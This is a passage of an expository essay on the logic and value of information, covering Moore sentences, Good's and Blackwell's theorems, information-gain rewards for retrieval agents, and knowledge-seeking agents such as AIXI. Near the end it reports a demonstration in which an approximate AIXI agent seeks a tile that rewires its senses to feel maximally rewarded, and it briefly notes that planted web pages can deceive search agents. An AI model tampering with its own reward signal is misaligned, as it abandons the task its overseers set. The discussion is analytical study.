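Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, not Robert Moore. Robert Moore mentions a related puzzle in his report: "P is true, but I don't believe P" is very odd to say, while "P is true, but he doesn't believe P" is ordinary.

Further investigation would not help, because a Moore sentence can be true but an agent can never know it. Suppose the agent knew $h \wedge \neg Kh$. It would then know both $h$ and $\neg Kh$. Knowing $h$ makes $Kh$ true, but knowledge is factive, so knowing $\neg Kh$ requires $\neg Kh$ to be true as well, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any truth $p$ that an agent does not know, because "$p$ is true and the agent does not know it" is then a truth that the agent can never know.

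After the announcement, the agent knows that the coin was heads and that it did not know this beforehand. Similarly, if the litmus test might change the acidity, the agent can learn only what the acidity was before the test. An agent therefore cannot always judge whether it has learned that a sentence was true by checking whether it now knows that the sentence is true. The check works for the side of the coin, because hearing about the coin does not turn it over, but it can fail for statements about the agent's own knowledge.

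### Learning how actions work

So far the agent has known from the start what its actions do. It needs this knowledge to interpret a litmus test or to plan to look and then bet. But in many cases an agent would have to learn the effects of its actions by trying them.

Suppose the agent can see the coin at all times and finds an unlabelled button next to it. If the button is deterministic, meaning that it always has the same effect on the same side, there are four possibilities: it leaves the coin alone, turns it over, always sets it to heads or always sets it to tails. After seeing one press with heads up and one with tails up, the agent knows what the button does, because no two of the four possibilities give the same results for both presses. The agent also knows that it has finished learning. If the state of the environment consists of $n$ yes-or-no facts, there are $2^n$ states, and one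 press in each is enough. With ten facts, that is at most 1,024 presses, provided the agent can observe every fact and get the environment into every state.

The situation is different if the button's effect might be unpredictable. Say the agent presses the button a hundred times with heads up, and the coin stays on heads every time. The button might always leave heads alone, or it might sometimes turn the coin over and not have done so yet. If the next press turns the coin over, the agent will know that both outcomes are possible from heads, so the button is unpredictable. But if the coin never turns over, no finite number of presses will prove that the button is reliable.

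One method still gets to the right answer eventually. After each press, the agent guesses that the only possible outcomes are the ones it has seen so far. If it keeps trying the button on both sides, and every possible outcome turns up sooner or later, there comes a point after which its guess is right and never changes again. Learning theorists call this identification in the limit. More generally, let a learner $L$ be a rule that takes the data so far and returns a hypothesis. $L$ identifies a hypothesis $h$ in the limit if, for every endless sequence of data $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ that the problem allows when $h$ is true:

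$$\text{there is an } n \text{ such that } L(d_1, \ldots, d_m) = h \text{ for all } m \geq n$$

The number $n$ can differ from one sequence to another, and the learner does not need to know it. This suggests how someone could know a general law that no finite amount of evidence entails, such as "the button never turns heads over". By the possible-worlds definition, nobody who relies on observation alone could know this law, because at every stage there is a world in which the next press breaks it. On the limiting account, a learner could know the law by having settled on the truth through a method that was guaranteed to reach it.

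An obvious objection is that the learner cannot tell when it has settled. Suppose that after a hundred presses without a change, it correctly announced that the law was established. An unpredictable button could have produced the same hundred results, and the learner would then have made the same announcement and been wrong. One reply is that this shows only that the learner does not know that it knows. Dretske accepted the same consequence for his own definition, and it will not trouble people who reject axiom 4. Another reply is that no other method could do better, since the same argument applies to any method that announces success after finitely many presses.

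Both replies seem right, but neither is much help to an agent that has to act now. A learner that guessed at random for its first million observations before adopting a sensible method would still identify the right hypothesis in the limit. One way to exclude such learners is to count changes of mind. After the agent has pressed the button once from each side, the method of guessing only the outcomes seen so far can change its answer at most twice, once for each side. But the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps pressing the button forever, so the agent has no reason, on this account, to stop experimenting and use what it has learned.

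### Acting on what one knows

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) gives a more practical reason why an agent would need knowledge, which he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a condition must be true whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must also know that the condition is true whenever it performs the action. For example, a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine cannot contact the bank, so it refuses to pay her. The bank's requirement is only about her account, but the machine cannot be sure of meeting it unless it knows her balance.

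Moses uses the definition of knowledge based on local states. The principle applies to what he calls conscious actions, where the agent's local state completely determines whether it performs the action. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent performs the action at some point without knowing the condition.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point where its local state is the same but the condition is false.
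3. Since its local state determines whether it acts, it performs the action there too.
4. It therefore performs the action when the condition is false, so the condition was not necessary after all.

The theorem needs the restriction to conscious actions. If a magnet under the table held back the agent's hand whenever the coin was tails, the agent would bet on heads only when the coin was heads, without knowing how it had landed. Moses notes that the theorem also does not apply directly to asynchronous systems, in which an agent does not control when it moves, though he says variants of it do.

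What an agent needs to learn to know that a condition holds depends on the whole system. In another of his examples, four agents in a row each start with a number, and the first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. The first agent has 75 and learns from a message that the second has 100. It cannot print 100 yet, because the third might have 150. But suppose every message takes one tick of a clock, and agents pass a number along only if it is larger than any they have sent before. If nothing more has arrived by the third tick, the first agent knows that 100 is the largest, because a larger number would have reached it by then. If there might be more than four agents, even seeing all four numbers may not be enough for it to know which number is the largest overall.

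When several agents must act at the same moment, each one's action is a necessary condition for the others', and the requirement becomes much stronger. Each must know the condition, know that the others know it, know that the others know that they know it, and so on without end. This is common knowledge, and Moses proves by applying the principle repeatedly that simultaneous action requires it. The sender and receiver on the unreliable line never reach it, because the receiver never knows that its acknowledgement has arrived. They therefore cannot use the bit as a signal for an action they must perform together or not at all.

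The principle allows an agent to act without knowledge, but the agent then cannot guarantee the condition. If the coin agent must never bet on heads when the coin is tails, it has to LOOK first with a perfect sensor, and it can never bet on heads with the noisy one. Moses gives the example of a legal system that jails only guilty people, in which the judge or jury must know that the defendant committed the crime. A court that convicts on strong but inconclusive evidence will, in some possible case, convict an innocent person on the same evidence. Most people accept some risk of this kind, in courts and elsewhere, because otherwise they could hardly ever act. How much risk is worth taking depends on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do, which the logic of knowledge does not represent.

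## Information gained from an experiment, and what it is worth

A court that convicts on inconclusive evidence and an agent that bets on a coin after one noisy report both act without knowledge in the logicians' sense, but both do better with the evidence than without it. Statisticians measure an observation's contribution either by how much uncertainty it removes or by how much it improves the decisions that follow. These measures can disagree, even for an agent that only has to bet on a coin.

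### Lindley's measure

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's theory to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. An experiment, in this sense, is any action whose possible results have known probabilities under each hypothesis, so LOOK and WATCH are both experiments. Let $X$ be the unknown that interests the experimenter, with one value for each hypothesis $h$, and let $O$ be the result. The information that the experiment provides is the average drop in entropy:

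$$I(X;O) = H(X) - H(X \mid O)$$

The expected information gain is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result, and it depends on the prior as well as on the experiment. An agent that starts undecided about the coin can expect 0.531 bits from a LOOK, while one already 99% sure of heads can expect only about 0.025 bits.

The expected information gain, meaning the average KL divergence of posterior from prior, turns out to be the same number. Written out, it is:

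$$\sum_o P(o) \sum_h P(h \mid o) \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid o)}{P(h)}$$

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so this splits into two sums. The sum with $\log_2 P(h \mid o)$ is minus the average entropy after the experiment, $-H(X \mid O)$. The sum with $\log_2 P(h)$ simplifies to $-\sum_h P(h)\log_2 P(h) = H(X)$, because the posteriors average to the prior, $\sum_o P(o)P(h \mid o) = P(h)$. The total is $H(X) - H(X \mid O)$, as before. Alternatively, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $P(o)$ gives $P(h,o)/(P(h)P(o))$, so the whole expression is the mutual information written as a KL divergence from independence.

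These quantities are equal only on average. Suppose the agent LOOKs once and the sensor reports heads. Its credence in heads is now 0.9, and its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. It then LOOKs again.

| Second report | Probability | New credence in heads | Drop in entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
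| Average | | 0.9 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

A report of "tails" returns the agent to its starting credences, so its entropy rises by the 0.531 bits it had lost. By KL divergence, this report is much more informative than the other, because it moves the agent's credences further. The divergence is minus the average of $\log_2 (q/p)$ under $p$. Because the logarithm is concave, that average is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, which is at most $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the divergence is never negative.

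The second look provides 0.211 bits on average, less than half as much as the first. It would have provided 0.531 bits alone, but the two reports share 0.320 bits, since an agent that has seen one can partly predict the other.

WATCH gives the agent no information about the coin. No number on the screen changes its credence in heads, so both the realised and the expected gain are zero. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, used the same idea to define surprise as the relative entropy between an observer's prior and posterior. He contrasted this with Shannon's entropy, which averages over possible data rather than over possible models of the world. By Baldi's definition, the numbers on the screen cannot surprise an agent who is uncertain only about the coin, however high their entropy.

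### Information about what?

That last condition matters because WATCH provides no information about the coin but 4 bits about which number the screen will show. If $X$ includes the number, the measure ranks WATCH far above LOOK for as long as the screen produces new numbers.

The choice of target also matters when nobody is interested in noise. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares the information that data provide about a parameter, which is Lindley's usual measure, with the information they provide about future observations. In the coin example, the parameter is the side that is up, and a future observation might be the noisy sensor's next report. Suppose the agent can either examine the coin with a perfect sensor or see the next noisy report in advance. The perfect sensor provides 1 bit about the coin and 0.531 bits about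 the next report. Seeing the report in advance provides 0.531 bits about the coin and 1 bit about the report. The agent should therefore choose the perfect sensor if it will bet on the coin, and the advance report if it will bet on the report.

Lindley's formula does not determine $X$, which someone must specify before anything can be calculated. This is hardly a problem for a scientist with a question, but it is for agents that maximise information alone, because they have no other purpose to guide what they try to learn about.

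### What a look is worth

The value of information is how much an observation raises the expected payoff of the best decision that follows it. The coin agent wins with probability 0.5 if it BETs without looking, and 0.9 if it LOOKs once and bets on the side reported, so the look is worth 0.4.

A second look provides 0.211 bits on average but is worth nothing. If the two reports agree, the agent makes the bet it was going to make anyway. If they disagree, its credence is 0.5 and neither bet is better, so it may as well keep its original choice. Its overall chance of winning is still 0.9. A third look provides only 0.120 bits, but it can break a tie, which raises the chance of winning to 0.972. An agent that considered one look at a time would stop after the first, even if looking had no downside and two more looks would help.

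Now suppose the agent may decline to bet, which pays 0, and a wrong bet loses 20. A bet made with credence $p$ pays $p - 20(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 20/21, or about 0.952. One look raises the agent's credence to only 0.9, so it declines whatever the report was, and the look is worth 0. After two looks, it bets if the reports agree. Both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01, so two looks are worth $0.81 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.61$.

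| Looks | Total information (bits) | Chance of winning the even bet | Expected payoff when a wrong bet costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.742 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.71 |

The information is the same for both bets, but the look that provides most of it is worth 0.4 in one and nothing in the other. This also suggests a different reading of the case of Hannah and her bank. With a bill due, she has more reason to check the opening hours because a mistake would have worse consequences. Accepting this does not commit us to Stanley's conclusion that she no longer knows the bank is open.

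### Good's theorem

In every column of the table, the figures stay the same or rise as the agent looks more. Philosophers came to the question of whether this always happens through a puzzle about probability. In one version, which the logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, a card from a full pack lies face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both 3/13 and 1/5 are correct, given the evidence behind each, so the puzzle is why anyone should prefer the figure that uses more evidence.

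In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent which maximises expected payoff never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson had a closely related argument. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and L. J. Savage proved one in 1954.

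Let $U(b,h)$ be the payoff of act $b$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. An agent that decides now gets the expected payoff of the act that is best under its prior. Because the probabilities $P(o \mid h)$ of the possible observations add up to 1, we can include them without changing the total:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_b \sum_h P(h)\,U(b,h) = \max_b \sum_o \sum_h P(o \mid h)P(h)\,U(b,h)$$

An agent that observes first will choose the best act under whichever posterior it then has. By Bayes' rule, $P(o)P(h \mid o) = P(o \mid h)P(h)$, so its expected payoff is:

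$$V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_o P(o) \max_b \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,U(b,h) = \sum_o \max_b \sum_h P(o \mid h)P(h)\,U(b,h)$$

The only difference is the order of the sum over observations and the choice of the best act. The agent that decides now must pick one act for all possible observations, while the agent that observes first can pick a different act for each. As Savage put it, "the person is free to ignore the observation." The agent that observes first can therefore still pick the same act every time, so it cannot expect to do worse.

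The two values are equal when the same act is among the best whatever is observed, which is why the second look is worth nothing in the even bet. Torsell's condition for equality is slightly too strict, because it requires the whole set of best acts to be the same after every observation. In the even bet that set changes, although the second look adds nothing. Betting on heads is the only best act after two reports of heads, but betting on either side is equally good after one report of each.

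### When the conditions fail

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions, one of which is that observing does not change what the agent is trying to find out. He illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure.

The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Even a free observation is not worth making if you expect someone to interfere with your brain so that you will conclude the opposite of what you see. The observation need not make anything certain, however. A glimpse in poor light might raise your credence from 0.5 to 0.8 without your learning any statement for sure. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that covers such cases, provided you now regard the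 coming change in your credences as a legitimate way of learning. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence in the form of likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under different hypotheses.

Finally, the payoffs must not depend on whether the agent looks, which is a serious restriction when other people can react. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne in which each of two players gets 2 if neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns the state and the other knows this, the other changes her move, and the informed player gets at most 1.5. Predictions can have a similar effect. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case in which somebody has predicted that the agent will look, and an informed choice is worth $0.50 while an uninformed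 one would have been worth $1.

In these cases, what happens to an agent depends on whether it is informed. Wheeler's main example is more surprising because nobody reacts to whether the agent is informed. The agent has imprecise credences, meaning that it uses a range of probabilities when it has too little evidence for a single one. Suppose it puts the probability that Germany will win the next World Cup anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone also tosses a fair coin. The agent can take a bet that pays €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany does not win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise, the agent loses €1. It can instead pay €0.50 to avoid the bet.

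If the agent has not seen the coin, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2, because it equals $p/2 + (1-p)/2$ for any probability $p$ the agent gives to a German win. The bet is therefore worth 0 on average, which is better than paying €0.50. But if the agent first learns that the coin landed heads, there is a match only if Germany wins, so the probability of a match is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the coin landed tails. Statisticians call this dilation, because the range widens whichever result the agent sees.

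Wheeler assumes that the agent judges each option by its worst expected payoff over the whole range. After the toss, the bet's worst expected payoff is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the agent pays €0.50 to avoid it. The agent can foresee that it will do this whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, it would rather take the bet than lose €0.50 for certain, so it would rather not see the coin, even for free. Good's proof fails here because the agent, once informed, will not choose the act that looks best to it before the toss. In Savage's terms, it is no longer free to ignore the observation. If it could commit in advance to taking the bet, seeing the coin would do it no harm.

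Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision theories. In the abstract of the published version, they prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. This seems a reasonable compromise, though some people will find even the permission hard to accept. The toss of a fair coin has nothing to do with football, so it is odd that hearing the result should make anyone pay to get out of a bet that was worth taking a minute earlier. One could blame the worst-case rule rather than the imprecise credences, but an agent with imprecise credences needs some rule for choosing, and each alternative has its own problems.

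### When one experiment is better for every decision

Good's theorem compares observing with not observing. An agent may also have to choose between two experiments before it knows what decisions it will face. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used the idea of garbling to characterize when one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision.

Suppose again that a friend reads the noisy sensor and passes on the report, getting it right nine times in ten. The friend's errors depend only on the report, not on the coin. The message is therefore a garbled version of the report. In general, an experiment with results $o'$ is a garbling of an experiment with results $o$ if there are fixed probabilities $M(o' \mid o)$, the same under every hypothesis, such that:

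$$P(o' \mid h) = \sum_o M(o' \mid o)\,P(o \mid h)$$

By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is worth at least as much as another in every decision if and only if the other is a garbling of it. The "if" direction is easy to prove. An agent that has seen the sensor's report can produce a message as good as the friend's by flipping the report with probability 0.1, so it can achieve anything with the report that it could achieve with the message. The message provides 0.320 bits about the coin, while the report provides 0.531.

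The hard half is to show that if the second experiment is not a garbling of the first, the second is better for some decision. Blackwell proved this for two hypotheses in 1951, which covers the coin, but left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many results. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) proves a slightly stronger version, in which the prior and the available acts are fixed and only the agent's payoffs vary.

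Some comparisons follow directly from the theorem. WATCH is a garbling of LOOK, because an agent that LOOKs can ignore the report and pick a number from 1 to 16 at random. WATCHing is therefore never more useful than LOOKing for a decision about the coin. Similarly, one look is a garbling of two, because the agent can ignore one of the two reports.

But for many pairs of experiments, neither is a garbling of the other, and neither is better for every decision. Suppose the agent can listen for a chime that sounds half the time when the coin is heads and never when it is tails. In the even bet, the chime gives the agent a 0.75 chance of winning, compared with 0.9 for a LOOK. But when a wrong bet costs 20, a LOOK is worth nothing, while the chime is worth 0.25, because it sounds with probability 0.25 and the agent can then bet on heads without risk.

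Lindley's measure does rank them. A LOOK provides 0.531 bits and the chime only 0.311. An agent that always chose the experiment with more bits would choose the LOOK, and would gain nothing from it in the risky bet. Lindley's measure never contradicts Blackwell's ordering, though, because garbling an experiment cannot increase the information it provides. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that if one experiment is at least as good as another in Blackwell's sense, it reduces expected uncertainty by at least as much for every concave measure of uncertainty. A measure is concave, as entropy is, if a mixture of two sets of credences is always at least as uncertain as the two are on average.

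When neither of two experiments is a garbling of the other, their ranking depends on the measure used. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that statisticians do not agree on what qualifies as a measure of information, and proposes a minimal set of requirements. If an agent knows which decision it faces, expected payoff is the obvious measure. If it doesn't, as is often true of scientists, bits are more useful, but using them means adopting a convention about how much different kinds of uncertainty matter.

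### Language models that search for information

The coin agent has two hypotheses and exact credences, but a language model that searches the web has neither. Using information gain with such a model therefore requires estimating its uncertainty from its outputs. Two studies from 2026 do this in different ways.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built an agent that operates apps on a phone and looks up documentation when its predictions go wrong. Before each action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. After the action, it describes the screen that actually appeared. The system averages the probabilities that the model gave to different words in each description, producing a distribution $P$ for the prediction and $Q$ for the observation. It then compares them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where $M$ is the average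 of $P$ and $Q$:

$$JS(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M)$$

This measure is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit, unlike KL divergence. The system adds a correction for words outside the model's top candidates and keeps a weighted running total for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the system searches manuals, source code and records of earlier tasks, and condenses what it finds into a short guide to the app.

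Li and colleagues tested the agent on AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 tasks in about twenty apps. The guides raised the success rate by six percentage points on average across several underlying models. With GPT-5 the agent completed 88.8% of the tasks, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard as of October 1, 2025. The six-point gain is the effect of the whole system, including the documentation, so it doesn't show how much the divergence contributed.

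In Baldi's terms, this divergence is about data rather than models of the world, which makes it vulnerable to noise. If an app displays the coin agent's screen, the best possible prediction gives each of the 16 numbers an equal probability, and the observation then picks out one of them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.83 bits every time, close to the maximum, even if the agent already understands the app perfectly. Since the divergence only triggers a search, the agent would do some unnecessary reading. The problem would be much worse if the agent received the divergence as a reward.

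Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, do use information gain as a reward. They train a model to answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching. To estimate what a search has contributed, their method works as follows:

1. The model generates a set of answers without the retrieved text, and another set with it.
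2. A separate model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" belong to one group.
3. The probability of each group is the sum of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in it.
4. The information gain is the entropy of the groups without the text minus their entropy with it.

Twelve answers per set were enough to bring the error below 0.02, taking an estimate from 64 answers as the standard.

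This estimate has an obvious weakness. If the retrieved text convinces the model of a wrong answer, entropy falls and the model would receive a reward for its mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore use a different quantity in training. Where $c^*$ is the group that contains the correct answer, the reward for a search is:

$$r = \log p(c^* \mid \text{with text}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{without text})$$

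The total reward for an attempt is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, plus the average of $r$ over the searches times a weight $\lambda$. Hu and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on seven. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 29.9% when only the final answer was rewarded ($\lambda = 0$) and 34.6% when $\lambda$ was 0.6. The best competing system of the same size reached 30.1%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached 39.1% and the best competitor reached 36.9%.

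The reward probably does help, since every positive weight gave a better average than zero, but how much it helps is less clear. Accuracy was 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0% at $\lambda$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, respectively. This uneven pattern suggests that part of the advantage at 0.6 is chance.

Hu and colleagues also examined the question "In what city was the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed?", which takes two documents to answer. One identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and the other gives Bolton as the city where Buzzcocks formed. The two together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. A reward computed for each document alone would undervalue them, just as an agent that considers one look at a time undervalues the second look at the coin.

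### Misleading text

Retrieved text can mislead a model by making it less certain or by making it confident in a false answer. In the first case, the model's entropy rises and the estimated gain is negative. Hu and colleagues regard this as a useful penalty because it discourages searches that return such text. In the second case, the entropy falls and the estimated gain is positive. KL divergence would not help, since it is positive in both cases. Only a measure that takes account of the correct answer, like the reward $r$, penalises the second case.

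The coin example shows how $r$ is related to Lindley's measure. Suppose the coin is tails and a LOOK reports heads. The agent's entropy still falls by 0.531 bits, and the KL divergence is also 0.531 bits. But the agent's credence in the truth has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, so $r$ is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits. For a correct report, $r$ is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. The average of $r$ over correct and incorrect reports is $0.9 \times 0.85 - 0.1 \times 2.32 = 0.531$ bits. This equals the expected information gain, which is itself an average of $\log_2 P(h \mid o)/P(h)$ over hypotheses and observations.

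The averages agree only if the agent is right about how reliable its observations are. Suppose someone has reversed the sensor without the agent knowing, so that it is wrong nine times in ten. The agent still expects to gain 0.531 bits from a LOOK and to win the even bet with probability 0.9. Its entropy falls by 0.531 bits every time, but the average of $r$ is about −2 bits, and the agent wins only one bet in ten, when it could have won half of them without looking. Good's theorem still holds, because it concerns what the agent expects given its own credences, which are wrong about the sensor.

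A page planted to deceive a search agent has the same effect as the reversed sensor, unless the agent allows for the possibility that the page is false. During training, the trainers can use $r$ to detect the damage because they already have the correct answers. An agent can't calculate $r$ when it is searching for an answer it hasn't been given. It can estimate how much its uncertainty has fallen, but a convincing falsehood reduces uncertainty just as well as the truth does.

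## Agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment

Even for an agent whose only goal is to learn, Lindley's measure needs a target, which is usually the whole environment. An observation is informative to the extent that it helps the agent work out which environment it is in. Most of the theory of such agents grew out of AIXI, a model of an agent that seeks reward rather than information.

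### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of an agent that could act well in any environment that a computer program could simulate. Its list of hypotheses contains all of these environments, including ones that are partly random, and its prior favours simple ones. If $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment $h$, the prior is:

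$$P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$$

An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's therefore starts with 1,024 times the credence. AIXI updates these credences by Bayes' rule, and predicts the result of an action by averaging the predictions of all the environments:

$$\xi(o \mid a) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(o \mid h, a)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the agent's current credence in $h$, and the observation $o$ includes a numerical reward. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under this mixture $\xi$, usually with later rewards discounted.

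*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents can do better in particular environments. AIXI also needs no separate rule for when to explore. If it faced the even bet on the coin and already knew the rules, it would LOOK first solely because looking raises its expected payoff by 0.4.

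This approach to exploration can leave AIXI permanently ignorant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but not necessarily those of other policies. Suppose one button reliably gives a reward of 0.6, and AIXI believes that a second, untried button probably gives much less. If the chance of a higher reward does not make up for the expected loss, AIXI will never press the second button. If its belief about that button is wrong, pressing the first button will not correct it.

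### Rewards from a teacher

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because its rewards have to come from a "teacher" who defines the task. The journal version (Orseau, 2014) added that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. Orseau proposed a knowledge-seeking agent, which predicts and plans as AIXI does but tries to maximise only information about its environment instead of reward. The general idea was older, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces agents that maximise information gain back to work by Storck and colleagues in 1995.

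In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau also argues that an agent cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. An agent that seeks reward, by contrast, may find a way to control the signal that delivers it. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a set of software demonstrations, shows this happening to an approximation of AIXI in a maze. The agent searches for reward until it comes within six steps of a tile that would modify its senses, then heads straight for the tile. From then on, everything it perceives is maximally rewarding, so it has no reason to do anything useful.

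The argument is good, but it depends on how the agent measures knowledge. An agent that valued unpredictable observations could build a random number generator and watch it. The coin agent would not need to build one because it already has the screen.

### Surprise and information gain

Orseau and his colleagues proposed three utility functions, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set side by side. For a single observation $o$ after an action $a$, they are:

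$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(o \mid a)$$

$$u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(o \mid a)$$

$$u_{\text{KL}} = \sum_h P(h \mid a, o) \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid a, o)}{P(h)}$$

The Square and Shannon agents prefer observations they thought improbable. The KL agent's utility is its information gain. Aslanides and colleagues write this utility as a drop in entropy, which equals the information gain on average. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a general theory of AIXI-like agents with other utility functions, which includes the Square and Shannon agents as special cases.

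The agents disagree about the coin. These are the expected utilities of a single step for an agent that has not yet looked:

| Agent | LOOK | WATCH | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.5 | −0.0625 | WATCH |
| Shannon | 1 bit | 4 bits | WATCH |
| KL | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | LOOK |

The Shannon agent goes wrong because it maximizes expected surprise, which is the sum of expected information gain and noise. The 1 bit from a LOOK is 0.531 bits of information about the coin and 0.469 bits of noise from the sensor's errors. All 4 bits from the screen are noise. In a deterministic environment the noise is zero, so the Shannon and KL agents maximize the same quantity. Orseau designed his 2011 agent for deterministic environments and acknowledged in the interview that in other environments it might stare at a detuned television forever.

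Leike describes how the Shannon agent can fail even without a screen full of random numbers. Two environments are equally likely. Action $\alpha$ produces a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, but it works one time in ten and ends the interaction otherwise. Action $\beta$ produces a 0 in both environments, but it works half the time and also ends the interaction otherwise. Only $\alpha$ can distinguish the environments. But if the ending does not count as an observation, the Shannon agent values $\alpha$ at 0.432 bits and $\beta$ at 0.5 bits, so it chooses $\beta$ and learns nothing.

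The KL agent will watch a screen when it can learn enough from doing so. Suppose it doesn't know whether the screen shows numbers from 1 to 16 or only from 1 to 8, and considers both equally likely. WATCHing now provides 0.311 bits on average. An agent that plans one step ahead would still LOOK first, for 0.531 bits. A second LOOK would provide only 0.211 bits, so the agent would then turn to the screen. If the screen showed 11, the agent would know the range at once and go back to the sensor. If the first three numbers were all from 1 to 8, a fourth would provide only 0.198 bits, and the agent would again go back to the sensor. Orseau predicted this kind of behaviour in the interview, saying that the new agent would not be a "monomaniac".

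The KL agent can also run out of things to learn. If only the side of the coin is unknown, the total expected gain from all its looks is at most 1 bit, the entropy of the coin, whereas the Shannon agent can collect 4 bits from the screen at every step indefinitely. Once the KL agent is practically certain of the side, all its actions have almost the same value to it, so it has no particular reason to do anything.

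### What the KL agent eventually learns

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the KL agent and proved several results about it. These results require the hypotheses to be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all computable environments can. The true environment must be one of the hypotheses and have a prior above zero. If the agent plans over an unlimited future, its total gain must also be finite, which requires either a discount or a prior with finite entropy.

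The main result is that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, as AIXI may never do. The idea of the proof is easiest to see in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, who use the same reasoning for a related agent:

1. A prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so the expected gain from the agent's plans must shrink towards zero.
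2. The agent always follows the most informative plan it can find. If even that plan has little to offer, so does every other plan.
3. The expected gain from a plan equals the average KL divergence of the possible environments' predictions from the mixture's, weighted by the agent's credences. A small expected gain therefore means that all environments with substantial credence agree closely with the mixture about what the plan would lead to.
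4. The agent's credence in the true environment does not shrink to zero. The mixture's predictions must therefore be close to the truth for every plan, including those the agent never carries out.

The third step also explains why noise has no value for this agent. If every environment the agent considers possible assigns probability 1/16 to each number on the screen, the divergence is zero, however unpredictable the next number is.

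Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent whose goal was only to predict well would not avoid them, because it could enter a sealed room where nothing ever changed and then predict all its future observations perfectly. The KL agent would avoid such a room because its goal is to keep learning, and there is nothing to learn there.

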